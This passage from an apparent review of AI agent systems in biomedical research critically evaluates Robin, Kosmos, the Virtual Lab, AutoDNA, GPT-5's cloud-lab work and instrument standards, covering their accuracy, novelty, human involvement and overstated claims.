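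That saves effort on weak ideas but risks neglecting unusual ones, because a hypothesis that loses its first few comparisons may get little further work. An Elo rating alone lacks the bonus that bandit methods give to rarely tried options.

Robin ranks hypotheses in a tournament, so the quality of the ranking depends on the judge. OpenAI's o4-mini generated the hypotheses, and a model from another developer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged them, which should reduce correlated errors. Both models are now old. Human experts first compared some of the proposals, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 if ten of the 30 were picked at random.

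The judge was also more consistent than the experts. When shown the same pair again, it made the same choice 88 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for the experts. This doesn't show that its choices were good, because a judge that always preferred the longer report would be perfectly consistent. The experts' inconsistency also makes them an uncertain standard. Google had a somewhat better check on its ratings, because higher-rated responses to difficult science questions with known answers were more often correct. It is harder to know whether this also holds for untested hypotheses.

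Robin's judge scored drugs on their scientific rationale, their pharmacology and the quality of the supporting studies. The criteria didn't include the value of the information a test would provide, so the top-scoring drug wasn't necessarily the one most worth testing.

Kosmos allocates its effort in each cycle based on its shared record, rather than through a tournament, and stops when it determines that the objective is complete. The academic groups that worked with it reported that valuable findings increased in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 that Mitchener and colleagues tested. The groups' estimates of the research time Kosmos replaced grew more slowly, roughly doubling between cycle 5 and cycle 20.

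### Where people stepped in

According to *The Virtual Lab*, a human researcher gave the agents high-level feedback. Even brief feedback of this kind can matter a great deal, since an instruction like "work on the newer variants" could set the direction of a whole project. But the agents did make some strategic decisions, such as choosing to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, instead of the more common full antibodies. Zou says this choice surprised him at first.

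With Robin, the abstract credits the system with all the hypotheses, experimental plans, data analyses and data figures in the main text. The rest of the paper describes a good deal of human work around them:

- People picked the top five drugs from Robin's ranking and carried out every experiment.
- They replaced the material that Robin wanted to use in its main test with one they had available.
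- They did the first stage of processing on the genetic data before Finch received it.
- Specialists wrote the instructions on which Finch relied heavily for dependable results.
- Someone decided when a candidate was good enough to stop.

Robin's reliance on people does not discredit the work, and Ghareeb and colleagues call the approach semi-autonomous. They say that Robin's plans were outlines that people still had to turn into exact protocols. However, the abstract also calls Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new drug candidate, and the claim of autonomous validation is hard to defend because people ran the validation.

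Scientists using Kosmos do nearly all of their work before and after a run. They choose the question and clean and label the data beforehand, and afterwards work out which findings matter. They can't intervene or approve steps during a run, which can last up to 12 hours, so the preparation is important. In preliminary runs for three of the seven published discoveries, different ways of preparing the data led to different results. The wording of the objective also matters. In a study of heart scarring, the objective named the statistical packages to use, and a human team had already developed the method.

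Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *The Virtual Biotech* also rates that system as semi-autonomous. The system's agents annotate and analyse trials by themselves, with human scientists involved in the process.

### What the laboratories found

Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job* reports that the Virtual Lab's agents produced their designs in a few days. They started from four known nanobodies and connected three existing programs. One suggested mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how the altered nanobody would fit against the virus, and Rosetta refined the predicted structures. A weighted score was then used to select 92 designs. In the terms used for Drexler's proposal, the agents were choosing and combining AI services that others had built.

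The laboratory of John Pak, a protein scientist at Biohub, tested the designs, and two showed particular promise. According to the commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, one bound to the JN.1 and KP.3 variants of the virus and the other to JN.1, unlike the nanobodies they came from. Two out of 92 is a low rate, but one good starting point can be enough for a drug project.

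Some accounts overstate the result. The reported gain was in binding, but Mitchener and colleagues write that the nanobodies neutralise the virus. A protein can bind to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells. Stanford University (2025) introduces the project as a search for a better way to create a vaccine, but a nanobody attaches to the virus directly and doesn't train the immune system as a vaccine does.

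Google reported two laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's proposals. Some existing drugs that it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited tumour cells at concentrations doctors could use. For liver fibrosis, it proposed targets that influence which genes a cell switches on. Drugs acting on these targets reduced scarring in organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. These results are encouraging, but much more testing is needed before the drugs could be used to treat patients for these diseases. Cells in a dish have no immune system or blood supply, and tests on them can't establish whether a drug would damage other organs, such as the heart.

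Robin went through two rounds of testing on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. In the first round, Y-27632, a compound that blocks the enzyme ROCK, improved this clearing. Robin then asked for an experiment on which genes the compound affected, which showed a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. In the second round, people tested ten more drugs, and ripasudil, a ROCK blocker approved in Japan for glaucoma, performed better than Y-27632.

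The first result led to a better second candidate, as it should in a closed loop. But ripasudil's better result could come from its dose, because the laboratory used it at five times the concentration of Y-27632. The researchers had taken the highest concentration that the literature suggested for each drug. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a definitive comparison needs further doses and longer tests. They worked with a standard line of eye cells, and didn't test the drug in animals or people.

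The papers on Kosmos and the Virtual Biotech contain only computational results, though collaborators had begun laboratory tests of Kosmos's proposal about the heart.

### How often the analysis was right

Finch calculated that ripasudil increased debris clearing 7.5-fold, while a human scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. Both results support the choice of drug, though a grant reviewer might judge it very differently depending on which number they saw. The human analysis included an extra step to remove background signal, but the background was minimal, so this step doesn't obviously explain the fourfold difference.

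Robin usually guards against errors in analysis by repeating it. Finch makes somewhat different choices each time it analyses the same data, so Robin can run it ten times and look for a consensus. This removes one-off errors, such as an odd decision about which cells to exclude, but not a mistake that Finch makes in every run.

For Kosmos, there is a direct measurement. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The percentages they give fit these counts:

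| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| From the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The second-to-last row matters more for discovery than the bottom row, which is the figure given in the abstract. A new scientific claim is usually an interpretation, such as "P causes the scarring", and little more than half of the interpretations were right. There were only 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. The developers blame Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The independent evaluators also found that Kosmos stated its claims too strongly.

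A typical Kosmos discovery rests on about 25 claims. At the overall error rate, roughly five of them would be wrong. Someone has to use the citations to find the errors, which takes time.

In the heart study, such errors appeared alongside a sound result. Kosmos looked for proteins that affect scarring, using inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment, and picked out a protein called SOD2. Of the 32 proteins it found significant, 31 were also on the human team's list of 32. One of its checks failed for technical reasons, and it moved on to another method without repairing the first. It then suggested that a particular genetic variant disrupts a site where a small regulatory molecule attaches. Current databases predict no such site there, so this part of its explanation was doubtful.

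Researchers in radiation biology have since tested three hypotheses from Kosmos more strictly, by checking whether randomly chosen genes would do as well. One hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes supposedly predicted which prostate cancer patients would stay free of the disease after treatment. The researchers compared this set with thousands of random sets of 12, because the activity of many genes in a tumour rises and falls together, so an arbitrary set can appear to predict survival. One of the three hypotheses clearly succeeded, one failed and one gave an ambiguous result.

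The Virtual Biotech's analysis of trials hasn't been checked in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that drugs aimed at genes active mainly in particular cell types were 40 per cent more likely to move from the first phase of trials to the second and 48 per cent more likely to reach the market. They also had 32 per cent lower rates of adverse events. These figures are relative, so if 10 in 100 of the other drugs reached the market, about 15 in 100 of the cell-type-specific ones would.

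That would still be valuable to a company choosing a target. But nobody assigned drugs to targets at random. If specific targets are more common in diseases where trials tend to go well, the pattern could appear even if specificity did nothing. A large dataset doesn't fix this, nor does it fix systematic errors in the annotation. If the agents misread 5 per cent of trials, or about 2,800, at random, the errors would mostly make the pattern harder to detect. But if the agents all recorded trials that companies stopped for lack of money as failures of the drug, the errors would favour the targets that rich companies prefer.

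### How new the discoveries were

The strongest claim for Robin was that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before, though the ideas behind the proposal were not new. Other researchers had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease, and earlier experiments had shown that one of them, Y-27632, helps these eye cells clear debris. Robin had read a paper reporting that effect. Once Y-27632 had worked, trying ripasudil, an approved eye drug of the same type, was a fairly small step.

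*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists S. C. Finnemann as an author of the later version of the work, which *Nature* published in 2026. Silvia Finnemann had co-written a 2021 study in which blocking the same enzyme restored debris clearing in defective eye cells, so part of the groundwork came from a specialist who later joined the project.

How much this reduces Robin's achievement depends on its purpose. Its developers wanted to shorten the delay between a finding and its medical use. As an example, they note that researchers understood well how the cancer drug dabrafenib works by 2010, but took another ten years to discover that it can protect hearing. Connecting published facts sooner would be useful, but it is a different skill from finding something that the literature doesn't contain, even though the results of both can be called "novel".

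The Kosmos paper has the same ambiguity. It counts three of its seven discoveries as reproductions and four as novel contributions. Of those four, two support existing findings and one is a new way to date events in the course of Alzheimer's disease. Only the fourth is a finding that the scientists who produced the data had missed. It is that certain vulnerable neurons in ageing mice lost the proteins that keep a particular fat on the inner side of the cell membrane. When that fat reaches the outside, it signals immune cells to consume the neuron.

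The evidence for this is better than for many computational claims because the pattern also appeared, although more weakly, in another group's mouse data, and a comparable trend appeared in human patients. However, all of the evidence comes from measuring which genes were active. No one had restored the missing proteins to see whether the neurons survived.

Reproductions make better tests than new discoveries because the answer is already known. In one run, Kosmos received unpublished measurements from the brains of cooled mice. It reached the same main conclusion as the scientists about how cooling protects the brain, and nine of its top 15 chemical changes matched theirs. Another run concerned the wiring of nervous systems, and the original preprint was already online. To check whether the model had simply memorised the answer, the developers repeated the run with models trained before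 the preprint appeared, and the main results held.

Google tried a similar test with bacteriologists who had worked out, but not fully published, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist proposed the same mechanism, but it had access to a 2023 paper in which the bacteriologists had published part of the answer. The bacteriologists also knew which question to ask, and choosing a question with a good answer is often a large part of the work.

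The Virtual Biotech's best-known proposal concerns B7-H3, a protein found on many tumour cells. The agents recommended targeting it in lung cancer with an antibody–drug conjugate, in which an antibody carries a toxic drug to the tumour. They also described the plan's likely weaknesses and ways to distinguish the product from its competitors. The proposal's match with a company's later programme suggests that the agents reached a plan professionals would fund, but it does not show that the plan will work, because companies often agree on targets that later fail. The agents may also have recognised a popular strategy instead of devising one, since companies were already testing conjugates against B7-H3 in people with lung cancer before the preprint appeared in February 2026.

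The team also examined a trial in ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, that had ended early. The agents suggested reasons for the failure and recommended using a biological marker to choose patients for future trials. Plausible explanations are easy to find once a trial's outcome is known. Only another trial, with patients chosen by that marker, could show whether the agents' explanation is right.

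### What a case report leaves open

None of these successes had a comparison group. The Virtual Lab's result, for example, might be due to the meetings, the critic, the underlying language model or the three protein programs. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give a single agent the same programs and test its designs in the same laboratory. Even then, 92 designs each would probably be too few. If the team had two successes and the single agent had none, the difference could be chance, because two equally good methods that produced two successes between them would give this result about a quarter of the time.

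Case reports are also hard to interpret because developers choose which results to publish. If a system's proposals hold up in 10 per cent of projects and its developers try it on 20 problems, they have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. A paper about that success could look much like a paper about a far better system. Ghareeb and colleagues used Robin to generate hypotheses for ten other diseases, but they report laboratory results for only one disease. Mitchener and colleagues chose seven discoveries to highlight and warn that repeated runs of Kosmos may not reach the same discovery. To judge either system, readers would need to know how many projects it attempted and how all of them turned out.

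The academic groups, several of whose members co-wrote the paper, estimated that a 20-cycle run of Kosmos did work that would have taken them about six months. The developers calculated about four months, or roughly 700 hours, by allowing 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 analyses. This calculation assumes that a person would have needed to do everything Kosmos did, but an experienced scientist might have read 60 well-chosen papers and skipped most of the analyses.

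The calculation also leaves out the human work that Kosmos creates. A report with three or four discoveries contains 75 to 100 claims. If each takes half an hour to check (an invented and perhaps generous figure), an expert would need about 40 to 50 hours. Preparing the data and dealing with runs that produced nothing useful would add to that. If developers logged these hours, a research group could compare the total effort of using such a team with that of doing the project in the ordinary way, or of giving it to a single general agent like Biomni.

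## Case reports of AI systems that run laboratory experiments

Robin, Co-Scientist and the Virtual Lab left the laboratory work to people. Other systems also control the instruments, so software and robots can run most of the closed loop. A technician who fills tubes by hand may notice that one is empty or that the plan makes no sense. When robots do this work, another part of the system has to catch such mistakes. The system also has to share machines and materials among several experiments.

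### Adam and Eve

Drug companies were the first to use robots on a large scale in biomedical research, to test big collections of compounds. Adam, a "robot scientist" that its developers first described in 2004, also chose its own experiments. According to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, it was the first machine to form hypotheses about what yeast genes do and then test them with laboratory robots. Its developers reported its discoveries in 2009, and manual experiments later confirmed its conclusions.

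Its successor Eve, from 2015, searched for drugs. An ordinary screen tests every compound, but Eve used statistics and machine learning to focus on the most promising ones. Its best-known finding was that a compound for treating cancer might also work against malaria. Like Robin's proposal of ripasudil ten years later, this was a possible new use for a known compound and still needed much testing.

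Adam and Eve each ran their loop as one system rather than a team of agents, and kept a complete digital record of every experiment. Later projects split the loop between organisations. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, describes a 2021 project that connected a company's control software to screening robots in a government laboratory. The software used Bayesian optimisation to improve a test of enzyme activity, and the robots had to try only 7 per cent of the possible combinations.

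A *cloud laboratory* lets outside users, including language models, run its instruments through software. *AutoLabs* cites Coscientist as an example, in which a planner based on GPT-4 breaks a chemistry goal into steps, looks up the instruments' documentation and sends commands to a cloud laboratory. A general model like this can attempt many more kinds of experiment than Adam could, but it can also give an instrument wrong commands in more ways.

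### Why physical work is harder to coordinate

The most useful checks happen before a robot moves, because even an accurate check on finished results can't save a ruined sample. If it adds the wrong liquid to the fibrosis group's last sample from a patient, nobody can get the sample back, whereas a literature agent that misreads a paper can read it again. Suppose one run in 50 contains a fault that would ruin samples worth 1,000, and an automatic check before the run catches 80 per cent of such faults. The check saves 16 per run on average, so the group should use it if it costs less than that.

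Samples also expire. Suppose the group has one microscope and two jobs for it. Living lung tissue will last three hours and needs one hour of imaging, while a set of preserved slides will keep for weeks and needs four hours. Imaging the slides first would ruin the tissue, while imaging the tissue first would only delay the slides by an hour. A scheduler can make the right choice only if the design agent includes the expiry time in its hand-off. The same is true of an auction, where the agent responsible for the slides might win simply because it has more credits.

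A busy instrument also makes every job wait. In the simplest model from queueing theory, with jobs that arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is

*u* / (1 − *u*)

times the length of an average job, where *u* is the share of time the instrument is in use. A microscope that is busy half the time makes a job wait for about one job length. At 80 per cent the wait is four job lengths, and at 90 per cent it is nine. An agent that earns credit for keeping the microscope busy could therefore spoil a lot of tissue. The group may do better to reserve time for living samples and let the microscope sometimes stand idle.

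### How AutoDNA divides an experiment

AutoDNA is an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that makes, copies and reads DNA. Its developers released a preprint in 2025 and published a later version in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language, and a team of agents based on language models plans and runs the experiment. The preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes six of them:

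| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Experiment planner | Designs the procedure and decides whether to try again |
| Literature researcher | Finds relevant methods in published papers |
| Reagent manager | Keeps track of the chemicals in stock and the limits they place on a plan |
| Hypothesis proposer | Suggests why a result was poor and what might improve it |
| Program developer | Turns the plan into code that the instruments can run |
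| Hardware executor and validator | Schedules and runs the code, then reports the results |

The experiment planner coordinates the team. It requests methods from the literature researcher, discards plans that need chemicals the laboratory doesn't have, and passes the rest to the program developer. After the experiment, it compares the results with the user's goal. If the results fall short, it requests an explanation from the hypothesis proposer and writes a new plan. The team has no separate reviewer agent to question whether the experiment was worth doing.

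Laboratory instruments from different manufacturers need different commands, so engineers usually write special software to connect them. In AutoDNA, the program developer reads each instrument's documentation and divides what the instrument can do into small functions called *atomic services*, which are tools rather than AI services. For example, a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one service for setting the temperature and another for starting. Each service has a plain-language description, so an agent can find out what the machine does and how to call it.

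Wu and colleagues compared the program developer's output with and without the descriptions. It wrote code that the laboratory could run when it had them, but only a general outline with no commands for particular instruments when it didn't. This comparison is the closest thing to an ablation in the preprint, and it is good evidence that the descriptions help. It isn't evidence that six agents work better than one, because the researchers didn't give the same services to a single agent.

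The program developer also checks its code against the instruments' documentation. In one test, it had left out the step that moves liquid into the plate, so the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. It found and corrected the omission before anything ran. It also added a command to close the tubes during heating, which the plan hadn't mentioned. An agent's check of its own work is normally a weak safeguard, but here the documentation gave it something outside its own reasoning to check against. ProtoPilot's checks on robot code work on a similar principle.

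The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* that the *Nature* version keeps this division of work. Haibo Chen, one of the developers, told *Nature*'s news service that in many other automated laboratories, experts still configure the instruments and AI handles only one part of the process.

### Sharing the instruments

AutoDNA separates writing code from scheduling it. The program developer agent writes each program as if no other program were using the instruments, so it doesn't need information about other users' experiments. The hardware executor, which tracks what each instrument is doing, then schedules the programs together.

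The executor saves time by merging similar jobs. If several programs need to move liquids between tubes, it can arrange the tubes in a row so that a multichannel pipette can make all the transfers in one movement. In the preprint, merging jobs made a set of DNA synthesis trials 3.6 times faster, taking under seven hours instead of the roughly 24 needed to run them one after another.

Jobs with less in common gain less from being run together. In another test, three users asked for different experiments at the same time, and two of the experiments needed the same heater. The executor paused the second job and reported the conflict. The program developer then rewrote that job's code to use a thermal cycler, which could hold the sample at the same temperature. The three jobs took 304 minutes instead of 473, about 1.6 times faster. Use of the heater rose from 55 to 79 per cent and use of the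 thermal cycler from 48 to 81 per cent.

According to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), the *Nature* version reports a 3.2-fold speed-up for protocols that run at the same time. The preprint's comparison was with running jobs in sequence, which is easy to beat. A good laboratory manager also runs jobs side by side, and an ordinary scheduling program can do so without a language model. The language model's more distinctive contribution was recognising that one machine could replace another and rewriting the code accordingly. Such substitutions need care in biology because two machines that reach the same temperature may heat at different speeds.

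### What AutoDNA achieved

The simplest test was to detect particular genetic sequences in eight samples. AutoDNA's measurements were statistically equivalent to those from manual tests, and both methods identified the same samples as positive. The *Nature* version also reports that the system identified and confirmed KRAS G13D, a cancer mutation that doctors had already detected.

In a harder test, the user asked the agents to improve a method of building DNA one letter at a time, first for the highest yield and then for the shortest time. Over several rounds, the agents compared two washing solutions and adjusted the ingredients. The share of strands that gained each new letter correctly rose from 93 to 98 per cent. When the agents tried to save time, the yield fell slightly, so they stopped.

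These gains matter more than they may seem to, because errors accumulate with each letter, as they do with each step in a chain of research. At 93 per cent per letter, only 56 per cent of eight-letter strands would be complete. In a follow-up measurement, AutoDNA's final method reached 97.7 per cent per letter, which would raise that share to about 83 per cent. But at that rate, only about 10 per cent of 100-letter strands would be complete.

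The developers describe the yield as comparable to that of human experts. They compared it with a result another group published in 2022, so nobody has shown that AutoDNA would beat a specialist who had the same robots and the same number of trials. But the agents chose which ingredients and conditions to vary, whereas many earlier systems needed people to specify those options in advance.

In the longest test, the agents converted a short sentence into DNA letters, made the strands, stored them, read them and recovered the text. 中村 (Nakamura, 2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that the run in the *Nature* version took 11,382 instrument operations and recovered the data without errors. An earlier run in the preprint used 9,365 operations on 25 instruments and took almost a week.

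Completing so many operations in sequence is difficult. If each one worked 99.99 per cent of the time and any failure ruined the run, only about a third of runs would succeed. The operations did not have to be quite that reliable in practice, because a real laboratory can recover from some failures and AutoDNA's encoding of the data included error correction. The result was also unusually easy to check, since anyone can compare the recovered sentence with the original. An experiment on whether protein P causes fibrosis has no known answer to compare with, and the robots could run it perfectly without settling the question.

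People built the laboratory and chose the kinds of experiment it can do. They still restock chemicals and other supplies and maintain the machines. 中村 points out that the result applies to particular experiments on equipment that people had already prepared. Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer at North Carolina State University who was not involved, called the system remarkable for its autonomy and for how easily it incorporates different equipment.

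### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project with a simpler division of work. One language model, GPT-5, designed experiments for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. The aim was to reduce the cost of *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The test protein glows green, so the robots could measure its light to determine how much each recipe produced.

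In Ginkgo's laboratory, each instrument sits on a cart with its own robotic arm, and a track carries samples between carts. A screen at the front of the room shows each robot's tasks for the day, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). GPT-5's experiments had to share the instruments with the laboratory's many other projects.

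In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe what the model, the software and the staff each did. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for each recipe, analysed the results, wrote notes on what might explain them and designed the next batch.

A validation program then checked that each design had the right plate layout, enough repeats and controls, and only ingredients that were in stock, in amounts the machines could dispense, before it reached the robots. Some designs failed, so the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed. Other software converted the accepted designs into instructions for the robots, using instrument protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written. The researchers deliberately kept GPT-5 from writing those protocols. This is close to the arrangement Drexler favours, in which a broadly capable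 model does a narrow task through an interface that limits what it can request.

Staff prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials, and also improved the experiment. GPT-5 flagged in its early notes that repeats of the same recipe gave very different results. Staff changed several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation between repeats on a plate fell to 17 per cent. Staff also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, improved the bacterial extract and switched to a different DNA template. The paper names eight people who handled materials and did manual experiments, and six who monitored the laboratory remotely.

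Only two of the 480 plates had serious design faults. In one, GPT-5 overrode a required volume to make room for more ingredients, so the wells received too much liquid. The researchers added a rule to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left each well with only two sugars, and the plate made no protein. That plate passed validation because its format was correct, even though any biologist would have seen that the recipe couldn't work. A reviewer agent that checked the biology might have caught the error.

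In the project's first three rounds, another language model played a principal investigator and scored GPT-5's designs, much as a reviewer would. The researchers used the scores to choose which designs to run. Some of the best recipes came from designs with high scores and others from designs with low scores. Results kept improving in the next two rounds, when the researchers used no scores. Other things also changed between rounds, so this doesn't prove that the scores were useless, but there is no good evidence that they helped.

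### How long it took and where the savings came from

The project took six months, according to the paper, but press accounts differ on its length. *Will self-driving robot labs replace biologists? Paper sparks debate* reports more than 30,000 tests in six months, while Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports 36,000 in two months, a period that covers only the last three of the project's six rounds.

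| Round | Plates | Recipes | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | It received the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | It could use some of the ingredients it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | It gained internet access, analysis software, more data and a paper on the best existing recipe; staff had improved the extract and DNA |
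| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Same approach as round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | The researchers scored its reasoning against experts' criteria |

The last three rounds therefore tested about 15,000 recipes. The six rounds add up to 28,008, though Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527. Their figure of 36,000 covers more than 580 plates, at least 100 of which were not part of the six rounds.

The cost of the protein fell by 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 per gram. The earlier figure came from the laboratory of Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford. The cost fell because a litre of the best new mixture cost about $1,280 instead of $1,676 and produced 27 per cent more protein.

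GPT-5 probably doesn't deserve all the credit for the cheaper mixture. Judging by the costs in the paper, more than four-fifths of the saving per litre came from using less bacterial extract and less DNA. The methods section lists the lower amounts as standard for all reactions, which suggests that people set them. GPT-5 still had to find ingredients that worked well with less extract and DNA, because a cheaper mixture that makes too little protein would save nothing.

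The researchers also compared their recipe with Jewett's using his laboratory's published figures and didn't report remaking his recipe at Ginkgo, so differences in the extract or equipment could explain part of the gain. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that staff carried out by hand in small tubes. In the plates that the robots used, the same recipe made only about a tenth as much protein, probably because less oxygen reached it. All the authors worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, which also paid for the study.

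The busy laboratory also affected the data. Samples were supposed to incubate for 20 hours, but sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 when other projects were using the robots. Until the fourth round, GPT-5 received only the amount of protein each recipe made, so it could have mistaken the effect of a longer incubation for an improvement in the recipe. From the fourth round on, it also received the actual incubation times. A hand-off from a physical experiment has to include what the instruments did as well as what was planned.

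### Research or optimisation

The project has started a debate about how far such systems could replace biologists. Part of the disagreement is over whether GPT-5 did research at all. People chose the problem, a single number measured success, and most of the work was trying different amounts of known ingredients, so GPT-5 could be seen as an expensive replacement for Bayesian optimisation. Ginkgo founders Jason Kelly and Reshma Shetty stress that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints.

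But GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 ingredients that weren't on its list and explained why they might help, which Bayesian optimisation can't do. Several ended up in the best recipes. It had also proposed some of the ingredients behind Jewett's low-cost recipe before the researchers showed it his laboratory's paper. It may have drawn these ideas from older publications, but finding relevant ideas in the literature is also part of a scientist's job.

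The case for calling this research is weaker when it comes to explanations. In the last round, recipes with spermidine, a cheap ingredient, made nearly twice as much protein as recipes without it. GPT-5 suggested that spermidine stabilises the machinery that makes proteins. But GPT-5 also chose which recipes contained spermidine, and it may have added it mostly to recipes that would have done well without it. To test the explanation, the laboratory would have to compare recipes that differed only in spermidine. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

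The new recipe also works better for some proteins than for others. When the researchers used one of the best recipes to make 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory method detected six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine. A scientist who understood why the recipe worked might be able to predict which proteins it would fail to make.

Smith and colleagues describe the project as "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for work that solves problems within an accepted theory. That seems fair, since much human research also improves known methods. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" and hoped that such laboratories would help medicines reach patients sooner. It remains unclear whether the language model was necessary, because nobody gave an ordinary optimisation program or a team of biologists the same robots and 36,000 recipes.

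Running more experiments can also produce more wrong conclusions. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley. In 2023 its researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days, but people still had to establish what the robots had made. Outside scientists questioned the findings, and the paper later needed a correction.

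### Common standards for instruments

AutoDNA's descriptions of instruments work in one laboratory. If every laboratory writes its own, an agent that can run a microscope in Shanghai won't be able to run one in Boston. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (August 2026) introduced a common format after a collaboration with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia research campus. The format is meant to work with any device that software can control and with any developer's model.

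Software called a driver connects each device to the agents through simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. ITWeb's *Anthropic’s model allows AI agents to control devices* explains that users can also record facts that the device's own software leaves out, such as the weight of a robotic arm. These facts often exist only in paper manuals or staff members' memories, so an agent can interview staff to collect them. The driver then creates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can change and which safety limits apply.

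For long or fast tasks, an agent can write a program that the devices run without calling the model at every step. This is quicker, but checks before the program starts matter more because the model may not be monitoring the run when something goes wrong.

Early trials had mixed results, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected a robotic arm, cameras and two other instruments in eight hours, a job that usually took weeks. They then deliberately created six faults, and the system blocked them all before any hardware moved. That is encouraging, but a system that missed a third of all faults would block six in a row about 9 per cent of the time. Because the researchers chose the faults, the test also left out those nobody had thought of, which are more dangerous.

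At the drug company Genentech, Anthropic's model Claude tried to clear bubbles from a liquid by repeatedly sending the same command. A person had to explain that the problem was physical. The reference file described what the instrument could do, but not what was happening inside the tube. If the sample had been scarce, each failed attempt might have wasted some of it.

Claude did better at QuEra, a quantum computing company, where four copies of it worked overnight on a program that restores a laser's settings. The time needed fell from 150 seconds to six, and the program succeeded in 99.3 per cent of 700 test trials, compared with 58 per cent for the engineers' version. Unlike a piece of lung tissue, a laser can easily be knocked out of adjustment and reset hundreds of times.

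The hardware standard works with the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's earlier standard for connecting models to software tools. Some laboratories already use that protocol directly. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a laboratory whose agents use it to check instrument status and start experiments. After three rounds, the laboratory found a version of an enzyme that made 37 per cent fewer errors in DNA sequencing than a commercial one.

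Agents also need to agree on what the data mean. AutoDNA's agents write to one another in ordinary language, which is flexible but can hide misunderstandings. If one agent reports "20 hours of incubation", another may not know whether this was the plan or the actual time. *Genesis-DB* describes a more formal solution, a shared database for Genesis, another robot scientist that studies yeast. The database has an *ontology*, a fixed vocabulary that defines each kind of measurement and how it relates to the others. Software agents can search the database and use it to plan experiments. But somebody has to maintain the vocabulary, and it may have no term for an unexpected result.

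The 2021 project with the government laboratory needed its own system for exchanging messages between the two organisations. A common standard could save future partners this work, but they would still have to decide whose experiment goes first and who pays for a ruined sample. Anthropic hasn't yet said when it will release its standard openly or who will govern it.

### Wet labs at Anthropic and Google

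AI developers have also begun to do biology themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed to Reuters that the company has a wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area (Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*). Anthropic does some of its experiments there and some with outside partners. One person familiar with the work said the company wants Claude to direct robots with little human help, but Kauderer-Abrams said the automation of laboratory work is at a very early stage.

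For now, human scientists do all the physical work in Anthropic's wet lab, according to a company statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). About 950 Claude agents searched the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, and the company announced that they had found a new system of enzymes. A biologist in Copenhagen replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and the report has not been peer reviewed. The project resembles Kosmos more than AutoDNA because the agents worked on data while people worked at the bench.

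Google has gone further in connecting agents to robots. *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, a Google Research post from October 2026, describes agents that design molecules, have robots test them and use the results to improve the next designs. Two papers accompanied the post, one on a system called VERID and the other on a test environment for designing aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a chosen target. Google reports that its agents found molecules that bind to proteins involved in cancer at concentrations of a few nanomoles per litre. This is strong binding but, as with the Virtual Lab's nanobodies, it is not yet evidence of a treatment.

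## Failures observed when AI systems work together

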